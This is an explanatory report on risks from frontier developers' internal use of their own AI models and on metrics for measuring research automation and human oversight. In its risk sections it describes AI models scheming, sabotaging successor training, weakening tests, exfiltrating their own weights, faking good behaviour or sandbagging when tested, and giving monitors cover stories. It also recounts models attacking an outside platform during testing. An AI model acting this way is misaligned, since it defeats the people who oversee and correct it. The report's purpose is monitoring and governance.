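# Monitoring risks from AI use inside AI developer organisations

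## What internal use is and why it is watched

Internal use is the use of an AI model by the company that developed it. Staff at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI use their own models to write code, run experiments and build the next models, often weeks or months before anyone outside can try the same model. The term covers unreleased models as well as versions of released models that outsiders do not get, with wider access to company systems or fewer safety filters. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in this broad sense. Much of the literature calls internal use "internal deployment".

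There is less agreement on where internal use begins. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) separates it from development and counts a model as deployed once it does useful work inside the company. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) draws a similar line between a research stage, in which the company trains and tests models in sealed computing environments, and internal deployment, in which employees use them for practical work. Such a line leaves out too much for monitoring. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal testing in July 2026. The wider definition of internal use, which covers any use by the developer, includes that attack.

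A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster, with varying degrees of human supervision. AI research automation means AI systems doing parts of the work of developing AI, such as generating ideas, writing code, and running and analysing experiments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines it in roughly this way and includes research on safety and security. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any use of AI that accelerates work on AI capabilities. The two definitions can give different counts, because an agent that takes over a task but does it no faster than a person is automation only under the first.

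### What AI does in AI research

Chan and colleagues divide the research into four stages. The first is choosing ideas about which technique might improve a model or what might explain an odd behaviour, and deciding which to test first. Models can propose and rank ideas. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes beating human experts. This is a narrow test, because picking the better of two ideas is a much smaller task than deciding what a laboratory should work on.

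Designing an experiment mostly means writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop with staff of frontier developers, academics and officials. Drawing on that workshop, Toner and colleagues report that AI appeared to give researchers the most value in engineering tasks, especially coding. One participant described generating around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone. Another said that on well-chosen tasks a model did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. These are anecdotes, and models have changed since mid-2025. Toner and colleagues also cite a study in which AI tools slowed developers down.

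Running an experiment can be as simple as starting the code, but for a large one, researchers have to spread the work over many machines, watch for signs of failure and fix problems as they arise. Agents can help monitor and repair these runs, though Chan and colleagues found little data on how well they do it. In the last stage, analysing results, AI systems already draw charts and look for patterns across many runs. Language models also grade other models' output at a scale human graders could not match.

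As agents take on more of this work, people may spend more of their time checking that experiments were sound. They also still have to set priorities, divide up computing power and interpret unexpected results.

### Why outsiders see little

When a company releases a model, customers, researchers, journalists and competitors probe it, and much of what they find becomes public whether or not the company wants it to. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces no such public information. Outsiders depend on the company to tell them which models it uses internally and what those models can do.

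Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, is one example of this. During training, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. Before opening it to wide internal use, the company held a 24-hour review of its behaviour, the first time it had done this for any model, because it wanted assurance that the model would not damage internal infrastructure. Staff received an early version on 24 February 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model's tests. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. By then, testing had shown that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, so Anthropic offered it only to a limited set of partners for defensive work. Outside groups, including government organisations, tested the model, but the public account of what it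 did inside the company during those six weeks still comes from Anthropic itself.

Even the length of such intervals is partly guesswork. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. For GPT-5, Delaney and colleagues could find only that METR, an outside evaluator, had access for three weeks before launch. OpenAI's own staff may have had the model for longer.

By late 2026 the gap between internal and public models was openly disputed. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told the news site Axios that both companies held unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal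 doesn't make it safe." Her other sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot test their claims.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to widen. He reasons that releasing a model takes time and effort that a developer could put into research, and that the faster research moves, the further a public model falls behind during a delay of a few months. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, also argues that a model too dangerous for the public is even more dangerous when it helps to build its successor. He is right about dangers that come from the model itself. The argument is weaker for dangers that come from users, because a filter's weaknesses matter less when every user is an employee the company knows than when determined strangers can try to get around it.

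### Four routes to harm

In April 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and hidden aims, published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an early and full account of the problem. In it, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued that the most advanced systems would run first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that built them, and that governance of this use appeared to be absent. They concentrated on two dangers, loss of control over AI and an unseen build-up of power in a few hands. They had little evidence because no public information existed on what permissions internal models held, and they called their own comparison of internal and public models speculative. Their scenarios and later work on insiders together give four routes by which internal use could do harm.

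Research may speed up without anyone outside the company noticing. When a model takes over research tasks, the company can build a better model sooner, then use that one to build the next sooner still. Its internal models could then become more capable than anything the public has seen, leaving governments little time to respond. Stix and colleagues illustrate the pace using an estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, meaning that after one year a developer needs a third of the computing power for the same result. If AI help raises the yearly factor from 3 to 9, an ordinary year of progress takes half a year, because 9^0.5 = 3.

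They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles it. Research moving three times as fast would improve algorithms 27-fold in a year and make an ordinary year's progress in four months. Either way, the example assumes that the speed-up lasts all year and that nothing else, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, limits progress.

Gains of this kind come from software, so an observer who counts chips and data centres could miss them. Participants in the Georgetown workshop broadly agreed that an extreme acceleration is possible, but disagreed widely on how likely it is. Some expected fast progress towards full automation, and others expected an early plateau. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the matter, because each camp starts from different assumptions about how AI research works and can interpret the same data differently.

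People may also lose understanding and control of the research, even if no model misbehaves. Agents produce code and experiments faster than staff can read them. Reviewers check a smaller share, and as they do less of the work by hand, they lose the detailed knowledge needed to spot mistakes. Errors then pass into the next model, and managers make decisions based on results that nobody has examined. Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen this gap because it produces more output to check while leaving fewer people to check it.

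Some direct evidence supports the early steps in this chain. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos Preview card, in a passage reproduced in the forum post *claude mythos preview system card*, that it often gave the model more means of acting and less frequent human attention than earlier models. Another passage, quoted in the post *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, gives the reason, which is that the temptation to oversee a model less closely grows as the model can do more on its own. Anthropic linked the change to the model's unusual reliability, which is a sensible reason to check less often but also makes the rare failure easier to miss.

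A third danger is a model that works against its developer. Training may leave a model with aims its developer did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. If the model hides those aims while pursuing them, which they call scheming, it can pass its tests and receive access to training code, data and evaluations. It could then corrupt the data used to train its successor or weaken the tests meant to catch it, and this sabotage may compound from one model to the next. It could also copy its own weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model) to a computer outside the company, where none of the developer's safeguards would apply.

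By early 2025, researchers had seen clumsy forms of scheming in controlled experiments. The Hugging Face attack shows that models under test can do damage outside the company, but it falls far short of showing that they would sabotage research or copy themselves outside it. Anthropic judged the risk from misalignment in Mythos Preview to be very low, but higher than for its earlier models.

The last route is misuse by people inside the company. An employee with access to a powerful model could steal its weights for a foreign government, alter training data so that later models serve him, or use the model to prepare a cyberattack or a biological weapon. He might have a "helpful-only" version, which developers keep for research and which complies with any request. Delaney and colleagues note that the model is both a tool for the insider and a target for theft. Stix and colleagues describe a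 more extreme case, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have sole control of a next-generation model and use it to gather political power, possibly even to stage a coup. Coups have usually needed many willing participants, but a sufficiently capable model could replace most of them.

These last two chains can end in some of the same harms, since a model and an employee can both sabotage research or steal the weights. But the warning signs for a model are in its behaviour and permissions, while those for an employee are in who has access and how the company vets those people.

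### What internal use is good for

The same automation could make AI development safer. Agents can speed up research on safety and security, and free people to spend more time on oversight by taking over routine coding. They can also do some of the oversight themselves, perhaps better or more cheaply than people. Chan and colleagues add that an agent leaves a fuller record than a human researcher, including logs of its actions, its written reasoning and its internal computations. A company can also monitor an agent at every moment, which few employees would accept. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it monitored all internal deployments that use tools.

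None of these benefits is guaranteed. Managers can spend the freed hours on making models more capable instead of on checking them. Safety research may also gain less from automation than capabilities research, because progress in safety is harder to measure, especially if models hide their misbehaviour. Full logs are much less useful if the agent's explanation of its actions is unreliable, and sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes left out their reasoning or gave the monitors a cover story.

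### Industries that regulate before sale

In other industries, governments do not wait for a dangerous product to reach the market. Stix and colleagues reviewed several and looked most closely at three in the United States:

- For certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, a laboratory must register with the health department before it may even possess them, and must submit plans for security, biosafety and incidents.
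- A company that wants to try a new chemical on a test market must first persuade the Environmental Protection Agency that the trial poses no unreasonable risk, and must state the maximum quantity and the maximum number of people exposed.
- A maker of a new pesticide needs a permit from the same agency for field tests and has to supply the results of earlier toxicity tests.

Kwon and Casper add nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and drug trials, whose protocols go to the regulator before testing starts.

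The comparison shows that oversight before sale is common, but it is less clear that the comparison carries over to AI research. The rule closest to a developer's daily work covers chemicals that a company makes in small quantities solely for research, and it is mild. The manufacturer assesses the health risk itself, warns the people exposed and needs no permit. Also, the government lists a pathogen because its dangers are already known, whereas a developer finds out what a new model can do by testing it and, to some extent, by using it.

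Permits for pesticide trials are based on toxicity results, but there is no agreed equivalent for a model that is helping to develop its own successor. Chan and colleagues have proposed metrics, and laws in California and New York now address risks from internal use. Even so, in January 2026 Toner and colleagues found that outsiders still depended almost entirely on companies' voluntary and incomplete disclosures. This leaves open what someone would have to measure inside a frontier developer to detect the start of one of these four chains, who would do the measuring, and who outside the company would check the result.

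## Turning a risk into an indicator

An indicator is a quantity that someone measures repeatedly, by a fixed rule, because it bears on a risk. "Heavy reliance on AI for research" is not yet an indicator, because two people could spend a month in the same laboratory and disagree about whether its reliance was heavy. Testing the models would not settle their disagreement. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) states that public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, reveal a lot about what AI systems can do but not how much those systems speed up AI development. Measuring that speedup requires evidence from inside the companies.

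Collecting such evidence requires deciding which claim to test, what to count and divide by, where to get the data, how and how often to sample them, who is responsible for the figure, and how people will use it. A hypothetical laboratory shows how much these choices matter. In one month it completes 1,000 research tasks that would have taken people 10,000 hours without AI. AI wrote most of the code or text for 800 of the tasks, which would have taken people 3,000 of those hours. In 100 of the 800, no person intervened between the request and the finished result.

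The laboratory can truthfully report its reliance on AI as 80%, 30% or 10%. AI did most of the writing in 80% of tasks, which shows how widely staff use it. Those tasks make up 30% of the hours that all the tasks would have taken people, which is closer to how much labour AI replaces. In 10% of tasks, AI worked without anyone stepping in. The share by tasks is higher than the share by hours because the AI tasks are smaller, and would have taken people 3.75 hours each on average, compared with 35 hours for the other 200.

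### From a claim to a number

The most relevant percentage depends on the claim being tested. If the worry is that research could accelerate unnoticed, the claim to test is that AI replaces enough human labour to change the pace of the work. The 30% bears on this most directly, although replacing hours of labour does not necessarily mean finishing research sooner. If the worry is that unchecked work flows into the next model, the 10% is more useful. The 80% fits neither worry well, yet companies have published similar figures. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

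Someone then has to define a task and say when AI did it. Delaney and colleagues want companies to report what share of software tasks a model can solve in the company's own code. They admit that this is hard to define, because it is unclear how to count and weight the tasks, and how much human review a task can involve before it stops being autonomous. A share based on task counts can also change when the work hasn't. If agents start logging each of their 800 tasks as two smaller ones, their share of tasks rises to 1,600 out of 1,800, or 89%, while their share of hours stays at 30%. But measuring by hours requires someone to estimate how long people would have taken to do the work that AI did.

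Intervention is also hard to define. Anthropic reports how much of its research its Claude models "lead". On a scale from the research group Epoch AI, this means that the model completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues object that a person can supervise, correct and approve work without understanding it. Counting interventions has the same problem, because the count does not distinguish someone who read the code from someone who only saw it fail and asked the agent to try again.

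The percentage depends on the denominator. The 100 tasks without intervention are 10% of all tasks but 12.5% of the tasks AI mostly wrote. The tasks included in the denominator can also change over time. Chan and colleagues point out that surveys miss gains from automation once researchers stop thinking of a task as part of their job. If staff stopped logging half of the tasks AI mostly wrote because they had become routine, the share by tasks would fall to 400 out of 600, or 67%, even though AI did as much as before. The laboratory could detect this by also measuring a fixed list of tasks every month, though that list would represent its work less well each year.

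Each percentage needs its own data source. Labels on code and documents could supply the 80%, but much of the output mixes human and AI work, so the company needs a system that tracks which portions AI wrote. The company would probably get the hours behind the 30% by asking staff, who may overrate a tool while it is new and underrate it once they are used to it. Agent logs could supply the 10%, provided they record people's actions as well as the agents'.

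Reading the records of 1,000 tasks takes time, so staff might inspect a random 100. If 10% of all the tasks had no intervention, the sample will usually show between 4% and 16%, and a rise from 10% to 14% the next month could be chance. Random samples also often miss rare but important cases. If five of the 1,000 tasks affected the final training run of the next model, a sample of 100 would miss all five about 59% of the time. Chan and colleagues' proposals avoid this by surveying staff each time the company makes a high-stakes decision, such as launching a training run, and randomly sampling ordinary code changes and analyses.

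How often to measure an indicator depends on how fast the risk could change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, argues that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, and recommends tracking several indicators in real time. That is realistic for data that computers already log, but people who are surveyed every week will soon answer carelessly or not at all.

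An indicator also needs an owner. The personnel department can take responsibility for headcount, the finance department for spending, and the managers of the computing cluster for how its machines are used. Reliance on AI has no obvious owner, and the people who know most about it have reasons to distort the figure. Chan and colleagues suspect that researchers may play down AI's part in their decisions to protect their reputations, and that companies may understate automation for fear of government intervention. Companies can also have a reason to overstate it. Toner and colleagues note that they may share figures selectively to attract investment.

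Finally, the figure should inform an action. As an example of a trigger, Sarma and colleagues suggest that if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research, planners should revise any scenario that assumes advanced AI is still far off. The invented laboratory would pass that threshold on the measure that gives 80%, but fall well short on those that give 30% or 10%. The trigger cannot work until someone specifies the unit and the denominator. Bodkin and colleagues raise a similar objection to all metrics of research automation. They ask what value would indicate excessive risk, and add that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed limits for the figures it publishes.

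An indicator can be useful before anyone agrees on a limit for it. Chan and colleagues expect companies to use such data to judge whether human review is keeping pace with AI output, and governments to use it to decide whether to require a minimum of human involvement. But collecting an indicator is hard to justify if no value of it would change anyone's decision.

### Five quantities and fourteen metrics

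Chan and colleagues offer the fullest list of things to measure, starting from five quantities. The extent of automation is how much of the research AI carries out. AI progress is how fast the resulting systems improve, with safety research tracked separately from capabilities research. The other three concern oversight, which they define as the extent to which a company understands its research process and exercises informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI output for errors. Oversight capacity is the company's ability to do this, which requires expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. Oversight achieved is how much oversight the company carries out, and oversight demand is how much the research needs.

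The oversight gap is the demand for oversight minus the oversight achieved. Suppose 400 of the laboratory's 1,000 tasks need a careful human check, and staff have time to check 300 but check only 200. The gap is 200 tasks. Hiring enough reviewers to check all 400 would not narrow the gap unless staff also checked more tasks, and a company may leave capacity unused because reviews take time and money.

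Automation can widen or narrow the gap. Demand falls if AI makes fewer errors than people do and rises if it makes more. Demand also rises if faster progress raises the stakes of each decision, so that the next model to be approved is a much larger jump in ability than it would be today. Capacity falls if automated research produces results that people struggle to follow, such as novel mathematics. The 400 in the example is a matter of judgement, because people weigh safety against speed and cost differently. Chan and colleagues therefore look at whether demand is rising or falling, rather than at its absolute level.

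They then propose 14 metrics in four groups. Experimental metrics come from tests of AI systems, survey metrics from questions to staff, operational metrics from records made during the research, and organisational metrics from the company's structure, budget and rules. In the table, feasibility is how easily a company could produce each metric, and sensitivity is how much it could lose by sharing it.

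| Group | Metric | Data source | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | AI performance on research tasks | Benchmark runs | High | Low |
| Experimental | AI against people and mixed teams | Controlled trials | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | Sabotage that oversight systems catch | Staged attempts in a sealed copy of the workflow | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
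| Experimental | Misaligned behaviour | Behavioural tests | High | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | Fall in computing power needed for a fixed score | Benchmark and training records | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Survey | Staff views on AI use and productivity | Periodic questionnaire | High | Low |
| Survey | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Questionnaire at each decision | Low to moderate | High |
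| Operational | How researchers spend their time | Time-tracking software | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Operational | Defects in AI output, by level of review | Review and bug records | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Operational | Attempts by AI to subvert the research | Monitoring and incident records | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Organisational | Number and performance of researchers | Personnel records | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
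| Organisational | How the company divides its computing power | Cluster job records | Moderate to high | High |
| Organisational | Computing costs as a share of research spending | Accounts | High | Moderate |
| Organisational | What AI may do without approval | Permission rules | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

These ratings are the judgement of Chan and colleagues. Four metrics have high feasibility: benchmark performance, misalignment tests, staff surveys and the share of spending that goes to computing. None of them measures how much oversight a company achieves. Four other metrics do, and the easiest of those to produce is headcount, which is only a rough guide because a company with many researchers may still review little. A company that started with the metrics that are easiest to collect would therefore learn a lot about what its AI can do but almost nothing about whether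 anyone checks the work.

For oversight, Chan and colleagues recommend starting with time allocation, permission lists and the survey of high-stakes decisions. The survey is a surprising choice given its low-to-moderate rating. They explain that the questions are simple to ask, but a company must first settle which decisions count as high-stakes and how to judge AI's part in them. For governments, they suggest confidential reporting, perhaps as industry-wide totals, so that no company has to reveal its strategy. Outsiders can already estimate headcount from sites such as LinkedIn, and the rough division of computing power from public information on spending.

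### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues instead organise the evidence by whether an AI system, or an employee who uses one, has the ability to cause serious harm, an inclination to do so, and a chance to do it undetected.

| | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | Scores on hard benchmarks; contribution to real research; ability to hide its reasoning | Behaviour when it appears to be unwatched; cheating on tasks in training; logged misbehaviour | Permissions; code that enters production without human review; share of known bad behaviour that monitors flag |
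| Insider | Extra help the internal model gives with weapons or cyberattacks, compared with public models | Background checks; breaches of security rules; number of staff flagged as a concern | Number of people at each level of access; number with versions that have weaker safety filters; logging of use |

The company uses this evidence to build a safety case, a structured argument that running the model internally is acceptably safe. Harm requires means, motive and opportunity, so in principle a company could base its case on the absence of just one. Delaney and colleagues advise against this because new evidence can undermine the argument about any single factor. They expect arguments that a model lacks the means to cause harm to weaken soonest, as models improve. Arguments that it lacks the opportunity hold up best when people regularly try to break the controls. In the long run, they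 think, safety cases will depend mostly on showing that the model lacks a motive.

Motive is hard to measure because models sometimes fake good behaviour when they recognise a test. The evidence on means has the same problem, since a model that deliberately underperforms will look less capable than it is. Evidence on the motives of human insiders is even weaker, because foreign agents are good at passing background checks.

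The invented laboratory's shares by tasks and by hours are evidence of means, because they show what AI contributes to real work. The 10% without intervention is evidence of opportunity. None of the three percentages is evidence of motive, so a laboratory could report all of them accurately every month and learn nothing about whether its model was trustworthy.

Delaney and colleagues say that a safety case should show that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of AI systems already available to the public, but need not show zero risk. This comparison isolates the risk specific to internal models. But the baseline changes with each release of a more capable public model, which makes the next internal model look less exceptional.

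### What each scheme leaves out

Delaney and colleagues take several of their measures of real research work from Chan and colleagues, so agreement between the two schemes on those measures is not independent support. However, the two schemes have different gaps.

Delaney and colleagues cover only intentional or goal-directed harm, not ordinary errors. If an agent misreads its instructions and spoils an experiment without anyone noticing, their framework excludes the mistake, while Chan and colleagues would count it as a defect. The harmful outcomes Delaney and colleagues list are sabotage, misuse and theft of the model, so research that outpaced everyone's ability to respond would appear in their framework mainly as a rise in means.

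Chan and colleagues say almost nothing about insiders. None of their 14 metrics covers how many people can use a model without safety filters or how the company vets them. They also don't explain how to combine the 14 readings into one judgement. Delaney and colleagues do more to address this second gap, since they require a developer to argue for a conclusion, present the strongest counterarguments and explain any evidence it omits.

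Neither scheme tests whether staff understand what they are building. Chan and colleagues make understanding half of their definition of oversight, but their metrics are counts of hours, people and defects. A researcher can spend all day reviewing AI output without understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues identify this gap and propose audits in which staff explain their work unaided. They are promoting their own remedy, but their criticism of the existing metrics is valid whether or not the audits would work.

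### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator changes before the development it tracks, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. Benchmarks can be leading indicators, since a model usually passes a test of a skill before staff rely on it for that skill at work. Records of what happens inside a company are mostly lagging indicators. Chan and colleagues concede that many of their metrics measure automation that has already occurred, and that there may be little time left to intervene once the figures look worrying.

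Other authors describe similar data as a leading indicator. Delaney and colleagues think that detailed reporting on automation could give governments and the public early notice of accelerating capabilities. For Sarma and colleagues, the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains is how much AI speeds up AI research. The same data can be both lagging and leading, depending on the event it is compared with. The share of tasks AI did in March comes too late to warn of automation in March, but it may be early evidence about the model that the laboratory finishes in September. If the company takes months to publish the figure, much of that warning time is lost.

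Benchmarks have a different weakness. They saturate when models score so close to the maximum that further progress no longer shows. Anthropic gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later. In a post introducing their metrics, Chan and colleagues remark that even the tasks behind METR's measure of how long a job AI can complete, which METR designed to resist saturation, can saturate quickly.

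The organisers of the Georgetown workshop were more concerned about missing tests. Toner and colleagues arrange research skills on a ladder of difficulty, from engineering through conducting experiments and generating ideas to strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of several benchmarks for engineering, a few for experiments and none for the top two rungs. The idea-picking experiment described earlier covers only a small part of the third rung. A realistic test of research leadership would need a company's code, data and records of past experiments. These are either secret or, if public, may be in the model's training data.

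Toner and colleagues also name three broader abilities that AI will probably need before it can automate most research. The first is completing long tasks, which METR already measures. The second is handling "messy" tasks, which have vague instructions, depend on a lot of context or involve other people, and whose success is hard to judge. Few measures of this ability exist. The third is picking up new facts and skills while working, as a new employee does, and there is no good measure of it. Progress on either of the last two could be an early sign of wider automation, because AI that lacks these abilities is less useful for most research.

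Their full list has 14 indicators, which they mark by how feasible and how valuable each appears to be:

- **Both feasible and valuable:** the length of tasks AI can complete, the measured pace of AI research, and researchers' impressions.
- **Valuable, but not marked as feasible now:** messy tasks, learning on the job, and the size and difficulty of the tasks that staff delegate to AI.
- **Feasible, but not marked as especially valuable:** benchmarks for engineering and for experiments, and the gap between internal and public models.
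- **Neither mark:** benchmarks for ideas and for strategy, the division of research spending, hiring patterns, and changes in what research tasks involve.

The benchmarks for ideas and strategy are in the last group, which is odd because Toner and colleagues say that full automation can come only after AI masters the upper rungs. One possible reason is that they expect little data on those rungs until shortly before full automation, so scores might stay near zero for years and then rise too late to help. They suggest tracking how long AI takes to climb from one rung to the next, which would give at least a rough idea of when it might reach the top.

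### Reading several figures together

Most of these figures are ambiguous on their own. Computing costs may take up a larger share of research spending because AI has replaced staff, because the company is training a bigger model, or because chips have become more expensive. A breakdown of computing use narrows the possibilities by showing whether the extra computing power went to training or to running models. If internal use and customers' use of the models both double, the company has probably just grown, whereas a doubling of internal use alone points towards automation.

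Chan and colleagues would be especially concerned if AI played a larger part in high-stakes decisions while defects in its output also increased. Incident counts also need to be paired with a second measure, the share of incidents that monitors catch. Suppose monitors record four attempts at sabotage in a month, and staged tests suggest that they catch half of such attempts. The true number may be nearer eight. If the company then improves its monitors until they catch nearly everything, the recorded count will double even though the agents behave as before.

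Sarma and colleagues likewise prefer several imperfect signals to one definitive metric. Combining signals works best when their errors have different causes. If the same enthusiastic researchers estimate both how many hours AI saves and how much it speeds up their projects, the two estimates will probably be similar and may both be too high.

Chan and colleagues also warn of a case in which most of these metrics would work badly. AI could take over nearly every research task while progress was still limited by one task that people did, such as setting the direction of research. The metrics would show heavy automation and little acceleration. If AI then learned to do that last task, progress could speed up dramatically while the metrics barely changed.

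Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that Toner and colleagues use to describe one possible future, shows how a small rise in AI's share of the work can greatly raise the limit on research speed. Suppose that AI does its share instantly and that everything else waits for people. If AI does 30% of the work, measured in human hours, the research can run at most 1.4 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.4). At 95% the limit is 20 times, and at 99% it is 100 times, so a rise that would look minor on a chart raises the limit fivefold. At 100%, people no longer hold the work back, and the limit depends on something else, such as computing power for experiments.

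This is a reason to record what people still do as carefully as what AI has taken over. Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether researchers keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. If they do, people will probably remain necessary for some time. In the invented laboratory, people still do 200 tasks mostly themselves, and the warning sign would be that list shrinking without new tasks replacing the ones AI takes over.

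## Measuring how much of the research AI does

The best-known measure of AI's part in AI research is the share of a company's code that AI writes. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure excludes drafts that nobody used. Bodkin and colleagues noted that Google and OpenAI report shares of at least 75%. These figures are poor guides to how far research depends on AI and probably overstate it.

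### The share of code

Any such count needs a rule for work done by both people and AI. Suppose an engineer asks an agent for a 200-line program and then rewrites 20 lines. A company that counts lines would record AI's share as 90%. One that credits each program to whoever produced the first draft would record 100%, and one that credits AI only with programs no person edited would record 0%. Google's and Anthropic's shares are comparable only if both companies use the same rule.

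Press accounts of the same Anthropic publication differ on how much of the merged code Claude writes. Fortune (2026) reported more than 80%, while a headline in the AI news site The Decoder put it at over 90%. The difference matters because Fortune also reported that Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. At that rate, an engineer who used to write 100 lines would now ship 800, of which the engineer would write 160 if Claude's share is 80%, or 80 if it is 90%. Claude could therefore write 80% of the code without having replaced any of the code that people used to write.

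Extra code is often worth less than existing code, because when an agent can write a program in minutes, staff will ask for tests, charts and one-off tools that nobody would have spent a day on. METR researcher Kwa (2026) points out that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. His estimate of how much more researchers achieve assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Anthropic's codebase presumably also includes the products it sells, and most work on those is not AI research.

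The code share understates reliance on AI in some ways. It doesn't count a model's work in proposing experiments or interpreting results, even if everyone follows its advice. From 80%, it can also rise by only 20 points, however much of the remaining research AI takes over.

### Epoch AI's scale

Measuring AI's share of the whole job first requires a list of the job's tasks. Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Its nearest match for a researcher at a frontier developer is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which is so broad that it covers almost everything an AI engineer does.

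Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a finer list of more than sixty tasks in six categories. One category, running experiments and systems, includes monitoring and repairing training runs, maintaining large computing clusters, and keeping models available to users. Epoch AI's staff rated how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. Anthropic has since adopted the scale and labels its steps AL0 to AL5.

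| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | All of the work |
| AL1 | Looks things up, suggests ideas or polishes text now and then | The work, much as before |
| AL2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive the task and review everything |
| AL3 | Does large parts under close direction | Make the decisions and join the parts together |
| AL4 | Completes most of the task from a broad request | Supervise, correct and approve |
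| AL5 | Completes the whole task | Little or nothing |

The scale describes how people and AI divide a task. It does not measure how hard or important the task is, so fixing a small bug and designing a training method can both be at AL4. The levels are ranked, but the steps between them need not be equal. A company with all of its tasks at AL3 and a company with half at AL1 and half at AL5 would both average 3, although the second would have far more work that nobody supervises. Reporting the share of work at each level avoids this problem.

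The result also depends on how finely someone divides the work. Suppose a researcher chooses an experiment, an agent writes and runs the code, and the researcher decides what to do with the result. As a single task this is AL3, because a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together. As three separate tasks it might be AL1, AL4 and AL1. Splitting the task would then raise the share of tasks at AL4 from zero to a third, even though the work is the same. Epoch AI splits a task when AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. It also divides tasks more finely where they require research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a new training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will have that taste.

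Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and suggests that companies could improve on them with internal tests. It also warns that its list of human research tasks could become outdated. For example, AI systems doing research may not need to write each other memos summarising results, and future systems might make progress by methods nothing like human research, which the list would miss.

### Anthropic's automation index

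On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published an index built on this scale. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it as one of three measurements, alongside figures on the oversight of agents and the division of computing power. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, describes the index as a prototype and reports that Anthropic plans to publish the measurements regularly.

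Anthropic tries to establish what AI did in its own research, whereas Epoch AI judged what current AI does in general for each type of task. Anthropic's Claude models use internal work records, including documents and messages from the workplace chat service Slack, to rate the work on Epoch AI's scale. The company then reports how much of the work falls at each level.

In February 2026, less than 1% of the work was at AL4. By August the share was 26%. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5. The 90% includes the 26% (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). At least 64% was therefore at AL3, where people still make the decisions, and less than 10% was at AL2 or below. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that Claude leads 26% of the work and "also collaborates"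 on about 90%, which readers could mistake for two separate shares.

The absence of AL5 work is less reassuring than it sounds, because Anthropic appears to use a stricter definition than Epoch AI. Epoch AI puts a task at level 5 if AI completes it with little or no human involvement. According to Mint, Anthropic's version requires the system to identify a problem, decide what work it requires, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without people. If an engineer asks an agent to fix a bug and the fix goes into use without anyone reading it, that could be AL5 under Epoch AI's wording but not under Anthropic's, because a person found the problem. The index could therefore show nothing at AL5 while a good deal of unreviewed work passed through the company.

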